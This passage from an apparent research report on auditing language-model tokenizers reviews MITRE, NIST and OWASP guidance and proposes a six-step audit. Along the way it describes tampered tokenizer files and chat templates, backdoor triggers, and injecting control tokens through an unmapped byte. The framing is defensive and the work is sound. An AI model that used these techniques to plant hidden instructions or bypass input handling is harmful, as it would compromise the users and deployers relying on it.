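MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, contains one of the most specific mentions of tokenizers. In the July 2026 version, an entry on unsafe AI files lists "tokenizer metadata" among the components an attacker might alter. Another entry, added on 31 July, covers changes to the files that prepare a model's input, including chat templates, role markers and "tokenizer settings". Such changes can insert hidden instructions or redirect an agent's tools without changing the weights.

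MITRE grades the evidence for each technique. According to its *Updates* (2025), the lowest grade, "Feasible", means that a technique has worked in research. The new entry has the next grade, "Demonstrated", but it predates the malicious chat templates that Düzgün found in November, which are a real attack of this kind. The broader entry on unsafe files has the top grade, "Realized", but it also covers malware hidden in model files, so its grade is not evidence that anyone has tampered with a vocabulary.

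NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a voluntary guide to attacks and defences, advises publishers of training data to release hashes so that developers can check what they download. Filtering may also remove poisoned samples, though NIST warns that finding them in a large collection may be very difficult. For poisoned models, the guide concludes that existing scans of model files are not enough and points to research on models' internal workings. Its section on supply-chain attacks does not mention tokenizers.

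In August, OWASP (2026), a nonprofit security community, published a new list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. The list starts with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. Supply-chain risks and poisoning are separate categories, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, but no category is specific to vocabularies. The ranking is based mainly on a community vote. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP also analysed real incidents (7,714 of them) for the first time, and that the results did not always match the vote.

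In the previous edition, OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* gave more specific advice about files, recommending signatures and file hashes for models from outside suppliers. It also suggested testing those models for tampering and poisoning, but called such tests "emerging techniques".

Developers publish system cards with new models to describe their own safety tests. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, has no section on tokenizers, under-trained tokens or backdoor scans. It does include a review of training data, but that review looked for cheating and unexpected actions by the model during reinforcement learning. Anthropic may run vocabulary checks without reporting them, or report them under another heading.

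Anthropic handles its legal obligations in a separate framework, which covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The system card does not detail the requirements of either, so it doesn't show whether they include vocabulary checks. It also doesn't show what OpenAI or Google do.

### Why an audit is worth running

The first argument for an audit is that ranking the whole vocabulary by the length of each token's embedding row takes less compute than running the model on a single token. An embedding table with 250,000 rows of 5,000 numbers holds 1.25 billion numbers, and measuring the length of every row takes about 2.5 billion operations. A model with 27 billion parameters needs roughly 54 billion operations to process one token.

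Audits have also led to repairs. Land and Bartolo reported several errors in released models and tools, and most of the developers acted on the reports.

| Model | What the audit found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | The tokenizer split HTML tags that had their own entries | Google's Gemma team released a fix |
| Yi | The same fault | The developer, 01.AI, advised against using the "fast" version of the tokenizer |
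| StableLM 2 | Entries for multi-digit numbers wrongly passed the reachability test | Disabling the "slow" version of the tokenizer fixed the error |
| Command R | Fragments of the English flag emoji followed by invisible characters | Land and Bartolo traced them to an open-source tool for extracting Wikipedia text, which now includes their fix |

The Wikipedia error may have affected other models, since anyone can use the same tool. Yi also has odd entries such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Land and Bartolo suspect that the text used to build its tokenizer had damaged line breaks, with the "n" left over from the code for a new line. Such errors can be a sign of a data problem that affects far more than a few vocabulary entries.

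Ordinary testing is unlikely to find faulty tokens, because few benchmark questions contain them. A vocabulary audit at least tests strings that nobody would think to type.

When an audit finds a fault, the repair can take little compute, since methods such as GlitchPatch need no retraining. NVIDIA notes that a single tokenizer may serve hundreds of derivative models, so one repair can also help many users.

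An audit could also help explain strange output that developers already see. Anthropic's staff reported that Opus 5 occasionally produced "glitchy" sequences, often switching language temporarily. The company's review of training also found single stray tokens from foreign scripts in otherwise coherent reasoning. These faults may be unrelated to the vocabulary, but if the same few tokens kept appearing, it would be sensible to check their embedding rows and training counts.

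### Objections to making it compulsory

Land and Bartolo recommend vocabulary checks to developers but do not ask regulators or safety reviewers to require them. The evidence supports the following objections, but they are not the published views of particular opponents.

There is little evidence of serious harm. NIST describes poisoning attacks as hard to carry out in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over training. Its three real examples are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and a malware classification service. All three kept learning from new data after release, and none of the attacks depended on an unusual vocabulary entry.

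One argument for audits is that few people have looked for tampering. *Tampered Tokenizers* (Holmes, 2026) reports that no existing scanner flagged HiddenLayer's changes to a tokenizer file. Attackers also have realistic ways to reach training data. NIST notes that some datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and replace its content. These points justify a check that takes little effort, but the risk is too small to justify an elaborate one.

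A second objection is that attackers don't need unusual tokens, so a search for under-trained ones would miss triggers such as Khilar's "Quartz ledger:". This objection has no good answer if the audit is meant to find backdoors. The case for an audit has to be that it finds faulty entries, configuration errors and altered files.

A clean result may also falsely reassure people. Suppose that 10 in 10,000 models have a backdoor, and that an audit detects a tenth of all backdoors and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance of a backdoor only to about 9 in 10,000. Anthropic similarly warns in its system card that fixed sets of known prompt injection attacks can give "a false sense of security". Reviewers can reduce this danger by reporting the result of each check separately and never declaring that a vocabulary has "passed".

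A pass mark is also hard to set. Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, so a rule that allowed none would have failed them all. Tang and colleagues' broader definition would make the counts far higher. A workable rule would need to cover narrower faults, such as an unexplained change to the tokenizer file or user text that becomes a control token.

Finally, reviewers have limited time, and other attacks are better documented. In one of Anthropic's prompt-injection tests, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither attack needed a flaw in the vocabulary. Anthropic sometimes omits resource-intensive tests for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. By that standard, a list of under-trained tokens would rarely be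 included in a safety review.

Most of a vocabulary audit is automatic, so the main human work is reading the results. If each confirmed token takes a minute to review, Command R+'s 75 tokens would take about an hour and a quarter, and Gemma 2B's 3,161 would take almost 53 hours. Sorting the tokens into groups, such as fragments of longer words, would shorten the review considerably.

### A six-step audit

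A practical audit starts with the checks that take the least effort. Running these first also prevents mistakes, because if the tokenizer file has two IDs swapped and the auditor doesn't catch it early, they will attach every later result for those entries to the wrong strings.

| Step | Access needed | Cost, where known | Result that calls for action | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. File integrity | The tokenizer files and a trusted hash or copy | Seconds | Any difference that nobody can explain | Errors or tampering in the trusted copy |
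| 2. Reachability | The tokenizer | One conversion to text and back per entry, without running the model | An entry meant for ordinary text that comes back with a different ID | Untrained entries that text can produce; partial characters |
| 3. Reserved-token handling | The tokenizer and the software that serves the model | A few conversions per control string, without running the model | A reserved ID in the encoded form of a user's message | Fake markers that influence the model as plain text |
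| 4. Weight indicators | The weights, and known unused tokens if the embeddings are tied | One pass through the embedding tables | Many apparently untrained entries that users can type | Triggers made of well-trained tokens |
| 5. Behavioural tests | The ability to run the model | About 15,000 prompts for the most suspicious 2% of a 248,320-entry vocabulary; about 745,000 to test every entry on three tasks | Repeated failures on an entry when similar control strings pass, or any harmful output | Payloads that appear only in other kinds of prompt |
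| 6. Comparison with a trusted base | Both models' files and weights, and clean fine-tunes for some methods | Seconds for a small adapter; unclear for large language models | A few tokens that changed far more than the rest, or that the model suddenly writes more often | Anything already in the base |

The hash in step 1 should cover the chat template and the tokenizer's settings as well as the vocabulary, because checking the vocabulary alone would have missed the malicious files that Düzgün found.

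For step 2, an auditor should test every version of the tokenizer that people will use. Many tokenizers come in a "fast" and a "slow" version, which should give the same output but don't always. The errors in Yi and StableLM 2 show that either version can be faulty.

Some unreachable entries are harmless. Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral have an entry for every possible byte, including the bytes for basic English characters. Land and Bartolo point out that the entries for those bytes are redundant, because the characters already have their own entries. An auditor should therefore look for unreachable entries that nobody can explain, rather than expect to find none.

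Step 3 needs to cover unusual characters as well as the written names of control tokens. StarCoder2's vocabulary has no entry for one of the bytes used in UTF-8, and its tokenizer replaces that byte with the end-of-text marker. Ordinary users will hardly ever send this byte, because it occurs only in characters that Unicode has not yet assigned. But anyone who did send it could put a control token into the model's input, even if the software blocked the marker's written name. Running every valid byte through the tokenizer would reveal the fault.

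The weight check in step 4 has to suit the model. If the input and output tables are separate, an auditor should examine both, since some gpt-oss tokens look well trained in one and untrained in the other. Land and Bartolo tested only BPE vocabularies and expect that results for the Unigram method could be quite different.

Steps 4 and 5 can disagree, and Land and Bartolo found that either can be the better guide. A model that strongly favours English may translate a foreign token when asked to repeat it, and so fail the repetition test on a token it knows. Some tokens also pass the test but still cause errors elsewhere. An auditor should check these disagreements by hand.

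Testing a random sample of the remaining vocabulary is a useful addition to step 5. If 300 sampled entries all pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the remaining entries would fail, though 1% of a 248,320-entry vocabulary is almost 2,500 entries. The sample can reveal a widespread problem that the weight check missed, but it is unlikely to find a few isolated faults.

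Only two of these results should delay a release on their own. One is an unexplained difference in the tokenizer file, because it could mean someone has tampered with the model. The other is a user message that produces a reserved ID, which developers can fix in the software that serves the model. An under-trained token normally needs a repair or a note in the documentation.

### New models, fine-tunes and merged models

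A newly pretrained model has no trusted base, so its developer has to skip step 6. But the developer has the training data, which is more useful for checking the vocabulary. Counting how often each token occurs in the final data directly shows which entries are under-trained, and the developer has to tokenize that data anyway.

Comparing the counts with the weights can also expose errors in how the developer prepared the data. If a token has a count of zero but its embedding row looks well trained, the count or the tokenizer must be wrong, or the model must have trained on different data. The supposedly unreachable entries that appeared in OLMo's training data are a related mismatch.

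A fine-tuned model usually keeps its base model's tokenizer, so step 1 is especially informative. If the developer added no tokens, the vocabulary should match the original exactly. Reserved-token handling needs retesting, because fine-tuning often introduces a new chat template or puts an unused control token to use.

If the developer did add tokens, steps 2, 4 and 5 should focus on them. Rakuten 7B, for example, is based on a Mistral model and adds thousands of tokens for Japanese. Land and Bartolo found under-trained fragments among the additions, including part of the name of Waseda University. The added tokens also formed a distinct group in the weights, so an auditor could easily examine them separately.

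A fine-tuned model that shows no suspicious differences from its base may still be compromised if the base came from an untrusted source. NIST cites research in which backdoors in pretrained models survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

Merged models need the most testing after they are built. If the original models share a vocabulary, an auditor can compare the merged model with each of them. If the developer has transplanted tokens from another model family, the most useful extra check is the before-and-after comparison of token rates that Liu and colleagues recommend.

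### Who should carry out the audit

Developers are best placed to run a full audit, since they have the training data and only they can correct a vocabulary before the expensive main training run. But relying on developers alone can let errors through. Land and Bartolo found vocabulary errors in released models, which the developers had either missed or not looked for.

Outsiders can fill some of this gap, even for closed models. Land and Bartolo searched a published tokenizer for Claude 2 for long entries contained in even longer ones. Some candidates caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none seemed to affect the Claude 3 models, which apparently have a different tokenizer. This approach works only if the developer publishes the tokenizer or the closed model shares one with an open model, and it cannot replace access to the weights.

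A compulsory safety review would make the checks more consistent, but it should require less than the full audit. A reasonable minimum would be the hash of the tokenizer files, an explanation of any unreachable entries, and evidence that users' text cannot produce reserved IDs. All of this comes from steps 1 to 3, which don't require running the model. Reviewers could ask for the later steps if something looked wrong or the vocabulary came from an untrusted source.

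Requiring the results of steps 4 and 5 would be harder to justify. These steps produce long lists with no clear pass mark, and publishing the lists could help attackers if some of the tokens weaken a model's refusals. A developer could share the lists privately with reviewers, but secrecy would achieve little for open-weight models because anyone can run the same search.

Whoever deploys an open-weight model needs to check it separately, because someone can alter the files after the developer's audit. MITRE describes a 2023 exercise in which the security company Trend Micro found over 8,000 private software registries exposed on the internet. About 70% of them let outsiders change their contents, and the registries held more than 1,000 different AI models. In another exercise that year, a researcher set up fake company accounts on Hugging Face. Real employees joined them and uploaded models,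 which the researcher could have replaced with malicious versions.

These exercises show that write access, which NVIDIA's and HiddenLayer's attacks require, can be easier to get than it sounds, though they are not evidence that attackers have altered tokenizers this way. A deployer should therefore repeat step 1 whenever the files change and step 3 whenever the serving software or chat template changes. Steps 2, 4 and 5 are worth running only if the developer has not published the results or someone has modified the model.

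Deployers can also limit the damage from anything these checks miss. NIST recommends treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that harmful output can do less damage. For an AI agent, that might mean requiring a person to approve payments or deletions. Human approval protects against triggers made of ordinary words or glitch tokens. It also protects against an altered tokenizer if the person sees the exact command the software will run.
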